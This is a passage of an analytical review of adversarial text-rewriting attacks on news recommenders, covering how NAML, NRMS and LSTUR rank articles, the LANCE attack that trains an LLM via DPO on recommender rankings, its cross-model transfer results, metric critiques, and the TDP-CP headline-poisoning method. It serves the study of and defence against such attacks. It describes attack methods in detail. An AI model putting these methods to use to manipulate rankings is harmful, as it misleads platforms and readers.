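# Transferability of adversarial text attacks across news recommender systems

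## How news recommenders read articles, and what a text attack changes

A news recommender ranks news articles for each reader by predicted interest. Platforms such as Google News and Microsoft News rely on recommenders because more articles appear each day than anyone could look through. The predictions are based largely on an article's wording, which publishers choose. A publisher can therefore try to gain readers with a rewriting attack, which rewords a headline or abstract so that the recommender ranks the article higher, while supposedly keeping the meaning. Because publishers rarely know what model a platform runs, the practical threat depends on transfer, which is how well an attack built using feedback from one recommender works on another.

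Recommenders for films or products can work with much less text, because each item has an ID and the system learns from the clicks or ratings attached to it. News articles go out of date too quickly for this. In *MIND* (2020), Wu, Qiao and colleagues found that more than 84.5% of the articles in a six-week log of Microsoft News had under two days between their first and last appearance. By the time an article has enough clicks to learn from, it has nearly stopped appearing, so the recommender has to rely on its text.

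In the small version of the Microsoft log, which the attack experiments use, about 32.9% of the articles a recommender has to rank never appeared in its training data, according to Zhao's (2025) thesis, *From Enhancement to Exploitation*. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rewriting attack on news recommenders that is also part of the thesis, puts the share at most articles, which this figure does not support. Still, an article that did appear in the training data may have been there for only a day and received few clicks.

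### From headline to ranked list

The recommender first splits a headline into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A text encoder, the language model inside the recommender, then adjusts each vector for its context, so that "One" in a headline about an Xbox One comes out as part of a product name and not as a number. An attention layer assigns every word a weight and adds the weighted vectors up:

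r = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_M h_M

Here h₁ to h_M are the context-adjusted vectors of the M words, the weights α are positive and sum to one, and r is the article vector. Training sets the weights, and a team's name usually gets a larger weight than "with".

For the reader, the system takes the articles that person has clicked before, turns each into an article vector in the same way, and combines these into one reader vector u. The score of an article for a reader is the dot product of the two vectors:

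score = u · r = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …

Sorting the catalogue by this score gives the reader's ranked list. The dot product is simple for a practical reason. An, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural News Recommendation with Long- and Short-term User Representations* that a platform can compute both kinds of vector in advance, so the step done while the reader waits should be as simple as possible.

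To train the whole model, developers pair each clicked article in the log with a few others that the same reader saw on the same visit but didn't click (four in the original papers). They adjust the model until the clicked article tends to score higher. The model therefore learns which wordings are associated with clicks, and the training doesn't reward headlines for being accurate.

A rewriting attack changes one term of the score, the article vector. If the new wording turns this vector from r into r′, the score changes by u · (r′ − r), where u is the reader vector. The attack helps with a reader if the shift points broadly the same way as the reader vector and is large enough to move the article above its competitors. All readers see the same headline, so the shift needs to suit many different reader vectors at once. The reader vector normally doesn't change unless the reader has already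 clicked the article, in which case the new wording also enters the reading history. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against rewriting, accounts for this by replacing the headline in histories as well as in the list of candidates.

### NAML, NRMS and LSTUR

Three recommender architectures, each built around a text encoder, recur in the attack experiments. All three date from 2019 and come from overlapping teams at Microsoft Research Asia and Chinese universities, so they may be more alike than three independently developed systems would be.

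*Neural News Recommendation with Attentive Multi-View Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents NAML, which encodes an article's headline, body, category and subcategory separately and uses an attention layer to weight them for each article. NAML represents a reader as a weighted sum of the vectors of the articles they clicked.

*Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces NRMS, which uses only an article's headline. Self-attention recomputes each word's vector from all the other words in the headline, several times in parallel. A second round of self-attention then recomputes each article's vector from the other articles in the reading history.

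LSTUR, designed by An and colleagues, uses an article's headline and its topic and subtopic labels. It runs a GRU (a recurrent network that processes a sequence in order) over recently read articles to capture the reader's short-term interests, and adds a vector tied to the reader's ID to capture lasting ones.

Later papers keep the names but not always the inputs:

| Architecture | Original design | Version in Zhao and colleagues | Version in Chen and colleagues |
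|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | headline, body, category, subcategory | headline and abstract, with categories | headline, category |
| NRMS | headline | headline | headline, category |
| LSTUR | headline, topic, subtopic | headline, topic category | headline, category |

The text encoders differ too. The 2019 designs started from GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors. Zhao and colleagues used BERT-base, a pretrained language model, in all three architectures and fine-tuned it on click data. Chen and colleagues froze BERT's table of word-piece vectors and trained the layers above it. Results for "NAML" in different papers therefore come from somewhat different recommenders. An attack that rewrites abstracts also has no effect on a recommender that takes only headlines.

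The dataset, though, is nearly always MIND, the Microsoft News Dataset, which covers one million readers, 161,013 English articles and about 24 million clicks between 12 October and 22 November 2019. Each record lists what a reader had clicked before, which articles the homepage then displayed, and which of those the reader clicked. Microsoft also distributes a sample called MIND-small, which it describes as having 50,000 users, but Chen and colleagues count 94,057 users and 65,238 articles across its training and development files. Neither version includes article bodies, for licensing reasons, which is probably why NAML came to use abstracts instead.

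Results on MIND also suggest how much a recommender's accuracy depends on the way it processes text. The usual accuracy measure is AUC, the chance (in percent) that an article the reader clicked scores above one the reader ignored, so guessing gets 50. On a sample of MIND, Wu and colleagues found that NRMS reached 55.43 with plain word-frequency features and 66.91 with the best neural encoder they tried. They also compared parts of the article. The headline alone gave 66.22, the body alone 66.32, and the headline, abstract and body combined 67.07. The average headline in MIND has under 12 words and the average body has 585, yet the headline predicts clicks almost as well as the whole article. It is also the easiest part for a publisher to change.

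### What the publisher can and cannot change

The attacker in this literature is a content provider who wants to promote an article, called the target article. Chen and colleagues define the attacker's limits most precisely. Their attacker may replace only the headline, under instructions to keep its meaning, and may not alter the category label, click records, reader accounts, catalogue or model.

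Poisoning attacks work through the training data instead. The attacker registers fake accounts or injects fake clicks so that the platform trains a model that favours the target article. Zhao and colleagues regard such attacks as relatively easy to counter, because platforms can look for fake users. Zhao adds that publishers often lack the means to create accounts and interactions, whereas they routinely edit their own articles. Altered text can also poison a model if it gets into the articles used for training. A rewriting attack happens at ranking time, after training, and changes only the input. The distinction would be less clear on a live platform, which may later retrain on clicks won by a reworded headline. The experiments avoid this by freezing the recommender while the attack is measured.

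Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with full access can inspect the model's internal numbers and work out directly which wording changes raise the score. ATR-2FT, an earlier rewriting method, needs close to full access in the version Zhao and colleagues tested, because they take the text encoder from the recommender and align the rewriting model's vectors with it.

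With query access, the attacker can only submit a text and observe the resulting score or rank. Word-substitution attacks use this access to change a few words of a text, query the model again, keep whatever raised the score, and repeat. Zhao and colleagues left one such method, TextRecAttack, out of their comparison because it needs repeated feedback on every article, and their attacker gets none on the target articles. Their own attack also needs query access, but only to collect ranks for rewrites of 3,000 practice articles. After that, it works without further queries. Even this gives the attacker more information than a publisher has, since a publisher can see how many visitors an article had but not its place in each reader's list.

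An attacking publisher with no access to the recommender has to guess, and might ask a language model for a more attractive headline or imitate whatever is popular. Zhao and colleagues doubt that imitation works well for news, because popular topics change quickly.

### What exactly transfers

Papers use the word "transfer" for rather different experiments. In each, feedback from a source recommender shapes the attack, which then runs on the attacked recommender. The experiments differ in what passes from one recommender to the other.

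An attack can transfer as a single finished text. The attacker rewrites a headline to raise the article's ranking in the source recommender, then submits the identical headline to another. If the article rises there too, the two models respond similarly to that wording. Chen and colleagues use this approach in most of their tests, submitting headlines from attacks trained against an undefended recommender, unchanged, to defended versions of it.

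An attacker can also transfer a rewriting model. The attacker uses feedback on practice articles to train a language model, which then rewrites articles that the source recommender has never ranked for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues train such a model on one recommender architecture and test it on another. Only the learned style of wording transfers, not any individual headline. Such an experiment needs a control in which the same language model rewrites the same articles without this training, because fluent machine rewriting might change ranks by itself.

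An attacker can also tune the attack on a substitute model, a recommender built or trained to imitate one the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker has full access to the substitute and hopes that an attack that works on it will also work on the real system. Success depends on how closely the substitute matches the real system, and therefore on what the attacker knew about that system's data and design. An attack can transfer from a close copy even if recommenders in general have little in common.

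Results for one of these attacks are weak evidence about the others. A headline fitted word by word to one model's quirks could fail on another model, while a general style learned from thousands of examples could still work. The reverse could also happen if two platforms use nearly the same text encoder.

### Reading the numbers

Chen and colleagues rank 300 target articles within a catalogue of 42,416, for 50,000 reading histories. Suppose the recommender did nothing but shuffle the catalogue. A target article would land on average in the middle, near place 21,200. Each of the first 50 places in a reader's list would hold a target article with probability 300 / 42,416, so the top-50 count, the mean number of target articles in a reader's first 50 recommendations, would be

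50 × 300 / 42,416 ≈ 0.35

These two numbers are the chance baseline, and real recommenders start close to the first. Zhao and colleagues report mean ranks before any attack of 21,001 for NAML, 20,970 for NRMS and 20,811 for LSTUR. A recommender that isn't guessing can still produce means like these, because the ranks of all articles for any one reader average out to the middle of the list. The mean rank of a broad sample of articles will therefore be near the middle too, give or take about 700 places for a random sample of 300.

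The top-50 counts before the attack are more informative. They were 0.29, 0.11 and 0.04, all below what random ordering would give, and the last two were far below it. An attack can therefore multiply a count like 0.04 and still leave the target articles in the top 50 less often than random ordering would.

Rank gain is the number of places a target article rises, averaged over readers and target articles. Two attacks can have the same rank gain but differ in how many readers are likely to see the article. If an attack lifts an article from place 21,000 to place 18,000 for every reader, the rank gain is 3,000, about 7% of the catalogue, but the article probably gains no new readers because nobody scrolls that far. If another attack lifts the same article from place 21,000 to place 30 for one reader in seven and does nothing for the rest, the rank gain is again about 3,000, but a seventh of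 the audience now has the article within the first 50.

Mean rank can even worsen while the top-50 count improves. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target articles without feedback from the recommender, the mean rank on NAML worsened from 21,001 to 22,193, while the top-50 count rose from 0.29 to 0.43. Some rewrites fell far down the ranking and others reached the top. The top matters most to publishers and platforms, so a paper that reports only rank gain omits the more important measure.

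Ranking against the whole catalogue is also odd because it includes expired articles. If most articles last under two days, many of those 42,416 had presumably expired by the day of the test. A live platform would not have offered them to anyone, so a position deep in the list is partly a position among expired articles.

Retained share measures transfer as an attack's rank gain on a different recommender divided by its rank gain on the source recommender. An attack that gains 3,000 places on the source recommender and 1,500 on another has a retained share of 0.5. The ratio has every weakness of rank gain, and it becomes unstable when the gain on the source recommender is small.

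The boost success rate is the share of cases in which the rewrite improves the rank, but the definition of a case varies between papers. Chen and colleagues count pairs of one reader and one article, and treat an unchanged rank as a failure. Zhao and colleagues count articles "boosted above the average rank across all users", which most naturally means that the article's mean rank over all readers improved. If an article rises by 100 places for six readers and falls by 1,000 for four, the pair count gives a success rate of 0.6, while the article count records a failure because the mean rank got worse by 340 places. A 0.57 from one paper is therefore not comparable with a 0.57 from the other. Under either definition, a rewrite that moved articles up and down at random would score about 0.5, so 0.55 is only slightly better than chance.

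Both papers call the top-50 count Expo@50, but Zhao and colleagues misleadingly describe it as the proportion of readers who see the target articles in their first 50 recommendations. Their figures behave like a count. They also report Appear, the frequency of target articles within the first 50 places, and it almost always equals Expo@50 divided by 50, up to rounding. Before the attack, for example, Expo@50 and Appear are 0.29 and 0.0058 for NAML, and 0.11 and 0.0022 for NRMS. A proportion of readers would fit this pattern only if no reader ever had two target articles in the same list, which is hard to believe with 300 target articles. Chen and colleagues explicitly define Expo@50 as a mean count and Appear as that count divided by 50.

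An Expo of 0.35 is the total for 300 target articles. At chance level, each one therefore appears in the first 50 places for about 0.12% of readers, or one in 848, not for 35% of them.

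## Experiments that train an attack on one news recommender and test it on another

The most direct test of transfer between news recommenders comes from LANCE, a rewriting attack by Zhao and colleagues. They trained a language model to rewrite articles using rankings from one recommender architecture (NAML, NRMS or LSTUR), then tested it on the other two. Target articles rose in rank on average in all six combinations, and the attack kept between about 17% and 97% of its original rank gain. The smallest gains could easily be chance, and the three recommenders have so much in common that the larger gains are weak evidence that the attack would transfer between platforms built separately.

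### How LANCE learns to rewrite

LANCE uses two language models, which Zhao and colleagues call the explorer and the reflector. The explorer, GPT-4o, writes many versions of practice articles so that the attacker can see which ones a recommender ranks highly. The reflector, the smaller open model Llama 3.1-8B, learns from those results and then rewrites the target articles.

For each practice article, the explorer writes five versions in different writing styles (journalistic or humorous, for example), three with different sentiments and six in the voices of different kinds of author. It is instructed to keep the core information. The 3,000 practice articles yield about 42,000 rewrites. The attacker uses the recommender's rankings to tell the good versions from the bad, so it doesn't need a theory about what makes an article rank highly.

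The attacker submits the rewrites to the source recommender and compares each one's rank with the original's. A rewrite succeeds if it ranks in the top K places and the original didn't, where K is a cutoff the attacker chooses. With K at 50, a climb from place 55 to place 15 is a success, but a climb of the same size from 100 to 60 isn't. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because readers rarely look further down the list.

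The rule for failures seems to contain a misprint. In words, Zhao and colleagues define a failure as a rewrite that doesn't improve the article's rank. The printed condition (Equation 5) is

R(rewrite) < R(original)

where R is the place in the list. Place 1 is the best, so a smaller number is an improvement, and the paper uses the same inequality elsewhere to define a successful attack. Read literally, the condition would classify every success as a failure too. The sign almost certainly points the wrong way.

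Zhao's thesis reprints the inequality in its chapter on LANCE, but a later chapter, on a related attack, defines failures as rewrites that stay outside the top K. The later definition counts a rewrite that climbs from rank 100 to rank 60 as a failure, so the reflector learns to avoid it, whereas the inequality, with its sign corrected, puts that rewrite in neither group. The results don't show which version the experiments used. Even the inequality as printed might produce a working attack, since it would still train the reflector to prefer rewrites that reach the top K over those that only climb.

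Zhao and colleagues also don't explain how they combined readers into one verdict per rewrite. Both conditions in the definitions refer to a single reader, but a rewrite can enter one reader's top 50 and miss another's. They are very unlikely to have used the mean rank over all readers, because it is around 21,000 for a typical article and very few rewrites could bring it under 50.

The reflector learns from pairs of one success and one failure for the same article, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. In LANCE, the recommender's ranking takes the place of the human judge. For an article t with a successful rewrite s⁺ and a failed rewrite s⁻, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small)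 is

loss = −log σ( β log [p(s⁺|t) / p_ref(s⁺|t)] − β log [p(s⁻|t) / p_ref(s⁻|t)] )

averaged over all the pairs. Here p(s|t) is the probability that the reflector writes s when given t, and p_ref(s|t) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more likely the training has made that particular text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant.

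At the start, the reflector and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the successful rewrite ten times as likely as before and the failed one a tenth as likely. With β set to 0.5 for illustration, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 2.30, σ gives about 0.91, and the loss falls to about 0.10.

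Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The constant β controls how far the model can drift from its frozen copy. Some limit on this drift is useful to an attacker because it helps keep the output varied and stops the model from repeating a single formula that happened to score well.

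The reflector receives very little information about the source recommender this way. It gets only pairs of texts labelled better and worse, without scores, article vectors or any part of the text encoder.

### Results on the recommender that supplied the rankings

Zhao and colleagues trained the three recommenders on clicks from 9 to 14 November 2019 and tested them on 15 November. They drew the 3,000 practice articles from the training days and the 300 target articles from the test day, so they tested the reflector on articles whose ranks it had not learned from. Each set was drawn equally from the least popular, middle and most popular fifths of articles. The main results are averages over five runs.

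The mean ranks of the target articles were as follows. Lower is better for the attacker.

| Who rewrote the articles | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21,001 | 20,970 | 20,811 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 22,193 | 22,901 | 22,241 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 22,304 | 22,692 | 21,983 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | 21,828 | 22,153 | 21,674 |
| LANCE | 18,125 | 18,677 | 19,375 |
| LANCE with Llama 3.1 as explorer | 19,846 | 20,737 | 18,732 |

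LANCE gained 2,876 places over the original articles on NAML, 2,293 on NRMS and 1,436 on LSTUR. Zhao and colleagues report the NAML gain over the originals as 2,479, but that figure is the gain over ATR-2FT, the best earlier attack in their comparison. Their NRMS and LSTUR figures are measured from the originals.

The boost success rate, here the share of target articles that improved, was 0.69 on NAML, 0.56 on NRMS and 0.57 on LSTUR. The top-50 count rose from 0.29 to 0.79 on NAML, from 0.11 to 0.41 on NRMS and from 0.04 to 0.08 on LSTUR. The recommenders' overall accuracy hardly changed, with AUC falling by at most 0.12%, as expected when only 300 articles in the catalogue were reworded.

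Simply asking a language model for a better-ranking article made the rank worse on average. Zhao and colleagues tried GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, each with and without examples of popular articles from the same category. In all 18 combinations of model, prompt and recommender, the mean rank worsened by 506 to 1,931 places, and the boost success rate was between 0.41 and 0.47. Prompts with the examples gave a slightly better mean rank than prompts without them in eight of the nine comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that the examples don't help.

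Fine-tuning Llama on news recommendation data, without any information about which rewrites succeed, didn't help either. The articles it rewrote had mean ranks between 21,742 and 21,972, again worse than the original articles.

In the variant in the table's last row, Llama 3.1 wrote the practice rewrites instead of GPT-4o, while the recommender, the reflector and the training method stayed the same. The gain on NRMS fell from 2,293 places to 233, while the gain on LSTUR rose from 1,436 to 2,079. Changing the model that wrote the practice rewrites reduced the gain on NRMS more than training on a different recommender did, as the next table shows.

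It isn't clear why the change helped on one recommender and hurt on the others. DPO works most naturally when the pairs come from the model being trained, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend an extra preparatory step when they don't. Llama's own rewrites come closer to meeting that condition than GPT-4o's, but this should have helped on NAML and NRMS too, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Results on the other recommenders

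Zhao and colleagues tested transfer by taking the reflector trained on each recommender's rankings and running it on the other two. For example, the attack trained on NRMS and tested on NAML gained 21,001 − 20,518 = 483 places. When trained on NAML itself, LANCE gained 2,876 places, so the transferred attack kept 483 / 2,876, or about 17%, of that gain.

| Source recommender | Attacked recommender | Rank gain | Retained share | Boost success rate | Top-50 count, before and after |
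|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | NAML | 483 | 17% | 0.53 | 0.29, 0.44 |
| LSTUR | NAML | 983 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.29, 0.74 |
| NAML | NRMS | 777 | 34% | 0.53 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| LSTUR | NRMS | 408 | 18% | 0.52 | 0.11, 0.20 |
| NAML | LSTUR | 1,395 | 97% | 0.58 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| NRMS | LSTUR | 1,111 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.04, 0.07 |

Attacks trained on a different recommender lost between two thirds and five sixths of their effect when tested on NAML or NRMS. They lost much less on LSTUR, where the attack trained on NAML did about as well as the one trained on LSTUR itself.

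The retained shares on LSTUR are high partly because the baseline is low. LANCE trained on LSTUR itself gained only 1,436 places, while the variant with Llama as explorer gained 2,079. Measured against 2,079, the retained share falls from 97% to 67% for the attack trained on NAML and from 77% to 53% for the one trained on NRMS. The lower baseline is fairer for comparing attacks trained the same way, since the transferred attacks presumably also learned from GPT-4o's practice rewrites. To measure how much an attacker loses by lacking access to LSTUR, 2,079 is the better baseline because it comes from the best attack available with access.

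LSTUR still stands out without the yardstick, since its two transfer gains are the largest of the six when counted simply in places. It was also the least accurate of the three recommenders before any attack, with an AUC of 60.41 against 68.49 for NAML and 66.39 for NRMS.

Attacks did not consistently transfer better between recommenders with similar inputs. NRMS and LSTUR both read headlines and ignore abstracts in this experiment. The attack trained on NRMS retained 77% of its effect on LSTUR, but the attack trained on LSTUR retained only 18% on NRMS. The LSTUR attack did better on NAML, which reads both headlines and abstracts.

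The top-50 counts are arguably a better test than mean rank, since LANCE trains its reflector to get articles into the top K and doesn't reward gains further down. On NAML, the attack trained on LSTUR raised the count from 0.29 to 0.74, which is 90% of the increase LANCE achieved with NAML's own rankings. The same attack achieved only 34% of the corresponding improvement in mean rank. The attack trained on NRMS raised NAML's count to 0.44, but Llama 3.1 with a plain prompt reached 0.50, so training on NRMS's rankings gave no advantage near the top of the list.

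The exposure is small in absolute terms. A count of 0.74 for 300 target articles means each article appears in the first 50 places for about one reader in 405 on average, compared with one in 1,034 before the attack. On LSTUR, the best transferred attack placed each article there for an average of one reader in 3,000. All four transfer results on NRMS and LSTUR remain below the count of 0.35 that a random ordering would produce.

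Zhao and colleagues also trained one reflector on the rankings of all three recommenders together. The resulting attack improved mean rank by 1,060 places on NAML, 796 on NRMS and 1,522 on LSTUR. This isn't strictly transfer, because the training data includes the attacked recommender's own rankings. The pooled attack beat every single-source transfer on mean rank, though only by 19 places on NRMS. It also had the highest top-50 count of any version on NAML, at 0.94. But its rank gains on NAML and NRMS were little more than a third of LANCE's gains when trained on each alone.

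That last result is some evidence against the idea that the three recommenders share one main weakness. If the same rewrites worked on all of them, adding rankings from two more recommenders should do little harm. But if a rewrite succeeds on NAML and fails on NRMS, then in pooled training NAML's rankings make that rewrite more likely while NRMS's rankings make it less likely.

Zhao and colleagues observe that the pooled attack did worse on NAML than the attack trained on LSTUR alone. This is true only of the boost success rate (0.56 against 0.58); the pooled attack did better by mean rank and top-50 count. They suggest that NRMS's attention mechanism makes it more sensitive to meaning than to style, so that its rankings confuse the reflector, but they didn't test this.

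### Could the transfer gains be chance?

Zhao and colleagues report the transfer results without error bars, so readers have to estimate the uncertainty. If each of the 300 target articles counts as one case, a boost success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about √(0.25/300) ≈ 0.029. The rates of 0.52 and 0.53 are within about one standard error of chance (0.5), the rate of 0.55 is 1.7 standard errors away, and the two rates of 0.58 are nearly three. Averaging over several training runs reduces the effect of differences between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 300 target articles.

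A cruder estimate for the rank gains assumes that the changes in the articles' mean ranks roughly follow a bell curve. An average gain of 483 places with 53% of articles improving then implies a standard deviation of about 6,400 places and a standard error of about 370 for the average, which puts the gain about 1.3 standard errors above zero. By the same reasoning, the gains of 408 and 777 places are also within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, the gains of 983 and 1,395 are about 3.5 standard errors above it, and the gain of 1,111 is a little over two. By this estimate, three of the six transfer results are distinguishable from no effect, and two of those three are on LSTUR.

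The transferred attacks can also be compared with the same language model without the training, instead of with an unchanged article. Llama 3.1 with a plain prompt is close to that untrained model. Compared with it, the six transferred attacks placed the target articles between 1,310 and 2,258 places higher. Measuring both the transfer gain and the same-recommender gain from this lower starting point gives retained shares of 35% to 98%. The boost success rates were also higher under transfer, at 0.52 to 0.58, than for plain Llama, at 0.44 to 0.45.

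These differences are harder to attribute to chance. They suggest that the reflector learns something from one recommender's rankings that is useful on another, even if part of what it learns is how to avoid the damage that a careless rewrite does. Avoiding that damage could help a publisher who already uses a language model to write headlines quite a lot, but it has no benefit for one who would otherwise leave the headline alone.

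The trained reflector does not appear to avoid damage by changing less, since its rewrites strayed slightly further from the original wording than plain Llama's did. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a rewrite shares with the original, LANCE scored 0.120 for NAML and 0.075 for NRMS, while plain Llama scored 0.140 and 0.083.

The control is imperfect because the plain Llama prompt came from earlier work and differs from the reflector's instructions. A better control would train the reflector on the same GPT-4o rewrites with the success and failure labels shuffled. Any gain that remained would be due to exposure to GPT-4o's writing, and only the rest of the original gain could be due to the rankings. Zhao and colleagues did try fine-tuning on news recommendation data, but this doesn't separate the two effects because it involves no practice rewrites.

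### What the three recommenders have in common

Zhao and colleagues interpret the transfer results as evidence of "shared vulnerabilities across news RSs" (recommender systems). They also describe the attacked recommenders as unseen, meaning that LANCE received no information from them during training. That is correct for the recommenders' rankings, but LANCE had indirectly learned much more about each attacked recommender than a publisher would know about an unfamiliar platform.

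All three recommenders use BERT-base as their text encoder. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it separately in each recommender, using the same six days of clicks by the same Microsoft News readers. They also trained the attack on articles from that period. The recommenders differ mainly in how they combine word vectors into article vectors and clicked articles into a reader vector, and in whether they use the abstract and the category.

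The experiment varies one part of a recommender and holds the rest fixed, so any of three causes could explain transfer between the three recommenders. Some wordings may attract news readers in general, and any recommender trained on clicks may learn this. BERT-base may have quirks that survive fine-tuning. Or readers of one American homepage may have clicked on certain phrasings in one week of November 2019. Only the first kind of weakness would reliably carry over to a platform with a different text encoder and different readers.

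Changing only the architecture, with the same encoder, click log and training objective, removed about two thirds or more of the rank gain on NAML and NRMS. Two real platforms would normally differ in all four, so I expect transfer between them to be weaker than in this experiment, although no published test of LANCE has measured it.

### Repetitions and other datasets

Chen and colleagues independently repeated LANCE, but only on the recommender that supplied the rankings. They needed working attacks to test defences, so they retrained LANCE with Gemma 4, a newer open model from Google, as the reflector. The table compares rank gains in the two studies, with negative numbers where articles fell. The plain prompting gains for Chen and colleagues were calculated from the mean ranks and LANCE gains they report.

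| Attack | Study | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCE | Zhao and colleagues | 2,876 | 2,293 | 1,436 |
| LANCE | Chen and colleagues | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| Plain prompt | Zhao and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | −827 | −1,183 | −863 |
| Plain prompt | Chen and colleagues (Gemma 4) | −98 | 196 | −384 |

The basic attack works again. The gain on NRMS is almost the same in both studies, but the gain on NAML is half as large in the study by Chen and colleagues. Their version of NAML does not use abstracts, which leaves the attacker less text to change and may explain much of the difference.

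With Gemma 4, the harm from plain prompting mostly disappeared, and the boost success rate was between 0.503 and 0.511, about what chance would give. A newer model may write headlines that recommenders score more like the originals, or some of the earlier harm may have come from rewriting the abstract as well as the headline. Either way, LANCE's transferred attacks would probably have a smaller advantage over plain rewriting if a current model wrote the plain rewrites.

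Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that LANCE moved the average article further up the list than plain prompting did, yet put fewer target articles in the top 50, where readers would see them. On NRMS, the top-50 count was 0.315 after LANCE and 0.395 after plain prompting. On LSTUR, it was 0.150 and 0.202. LANCE had the higher count only on NAML, with 0.134 against 0.124. The comparison isn't quite fair to LANCE, because the plain prompts went to a much larger version of Gemma 4 than the one that Chen and colleagues trained as the reflector. None of their experiments trains an attack on one architecture and tests it on another, so they neither confirm nor contradict the retained shares.

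Zhao's thesis also tests LANCE on the source recommender with both versions of the Microsoft News data, using only political news and 1,500 practice articles. On NAML, the attack improved an article's rank for 67% of reader-article pairs in MIND-small and 50% in the full dataset, MIND-large. The corresponding figures were 57% and 53% on NRMS, and 53% and 51% on LSTUR. A successor attack in the same thesis, which also tries to preserve an article's political slant, dropped from 86% on MIND-small to 52% on MIND-large against NAML.

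The gain in exposure, which the thesis measures as the share of readers with at least one target article among their top recommendations, shrank even more sharply. On NAML, LANCE raised this share from 44% to 89% with MIND-small, but only from 6.9% to 7.4% with MIND-large. This may be because the practice articles made up a smaller part of the larger dataset, or because a recommender trained on more clicks depends less on incidental wording. The thesis doesn't separate these explanations. But an attack that barely affects the recommender it was trained on has little effect to transfer, and a large platform trains on far more clicks than MIND-large contains. The transfer experiment used only MIND-small.

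Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, in English, and they name two others that could extend the work. One is Adressa, a Norwegian news dataset, and the other is *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024), which contains logs from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet covering over a million users and more than 125,000 articles. Unlike MIND, EB-NeRD includes the full text of the articles, so an experimenter could also measure the effect of a publisher rewriting the body. A recommender trained on it would have learned from different readers, a different language and a different house style. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rewriting attack on either dataset, or on a news recommender in any language other than English.

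## Experiments that tune an attack on a substitute model

An attacker without access to a platform's recommender can tune an attack on a substitute model instead. Two experiments did this before LANCE. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests TDP-CP, which edits the headlines that news recommenders learn from. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) tests ATR, which rewrites descriptions of books and other products. TDP-CP worked almost as well when tuned on a substitute, while the main version of ATR kept between 29% and 89% of its rank gain on books. But the attacker in TDP-CP can do things that no ordinary publisher can, and ATR's substitute learned from the attacked recommender's scores.

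### Why attackers build substitutes

A platform may notice or block an account that submits thousands of test texts, but an attacker has full access to a local model and can run it as often as they like. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), which presents an attack that forges clicks, describes using substitute models as common practice for much the same reasons. In a poisoning attack, the attacker also sees no result until the platform retrains its recommender.

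The attacker can train the substitute on data that resembles the platform's, as in TDP-CP, or fit it to the platform's outputs, as in ATR. The attack transfers if rewordings that raise an article's score on the substitute also raise its score for most readers on the attacked recommender.

Predicting the platform's rankings accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for a substitute to produce attacks that work on the platform. Suppose a platform ranks articles almost entirely by topic label. A substitute could reproduce its rankings closely while giving headline words an influence they don't have on the platform. Tuning an attack on that substitute would produce wordings that have no effect on the platform's rankings.

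### TDP-CP: editing old headlines

TDP-CP is a poisoning attack that edits the headlines of older articles that readers have already clicked. Each edit replaces one word with a word from the target article's headline, and the target article itself is unchanged. When the platform next trains its recommender, the log contains clicks on headlines that share words with the target's headline, so the new model tends to score the target article higher.

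Each edit uses up part of a detection budget:

cost = share of readers who clicked the article + distance between the two words

The distance comes from GloVe word vectors and runs from 0 to 1. The main experiment allowed 30 edits and a total cost of 40. Taken literally, the cost limit hardly restricts the attack, because 30 edits would exceed it only if they averaged more than 1.33 each, which would require more than a third of all readers to have clicked the average edited article. A small word distance also doesn't guarantee that the headline keeps its meaning, since GloVe gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, including opposites such as "win" and "lose". Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether readers noticed the edits.

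A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, chooses the edits. Its reward is the target article's ranking on the substitute. Retraining the substitute after each attempt took about a minute, so Zhang and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its data changed slightly. An estimate took about 1.4 seconds and came within 2% of the result of retraining.

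The substitute averages the scores of LSTUR and NPA, another 2019 news recommender, which uses the reader's ID to decide how much weight each word gets. The attacked recommenders were NAML, NRMS and DeepFM, a general model for predicting clicks. With this method, an attacker can adjust the balance between LSTUR and NPA to match the platform's recommendations, but in the experiment both had equal weight, so the substitute was not tuned to the attacked recommenders.

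Zhang and colleagues measured the target article's mean reciprocal rank (MRR). They divided 1 by the article's rank for each reader, then averaged the results across readers. First place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1, so a higher MRR is better for the attacker.

| Edits to old headlines | DeepFM | NAML | NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| Random | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
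| Simple rule, no substitute | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| TDP-CP | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.328 |

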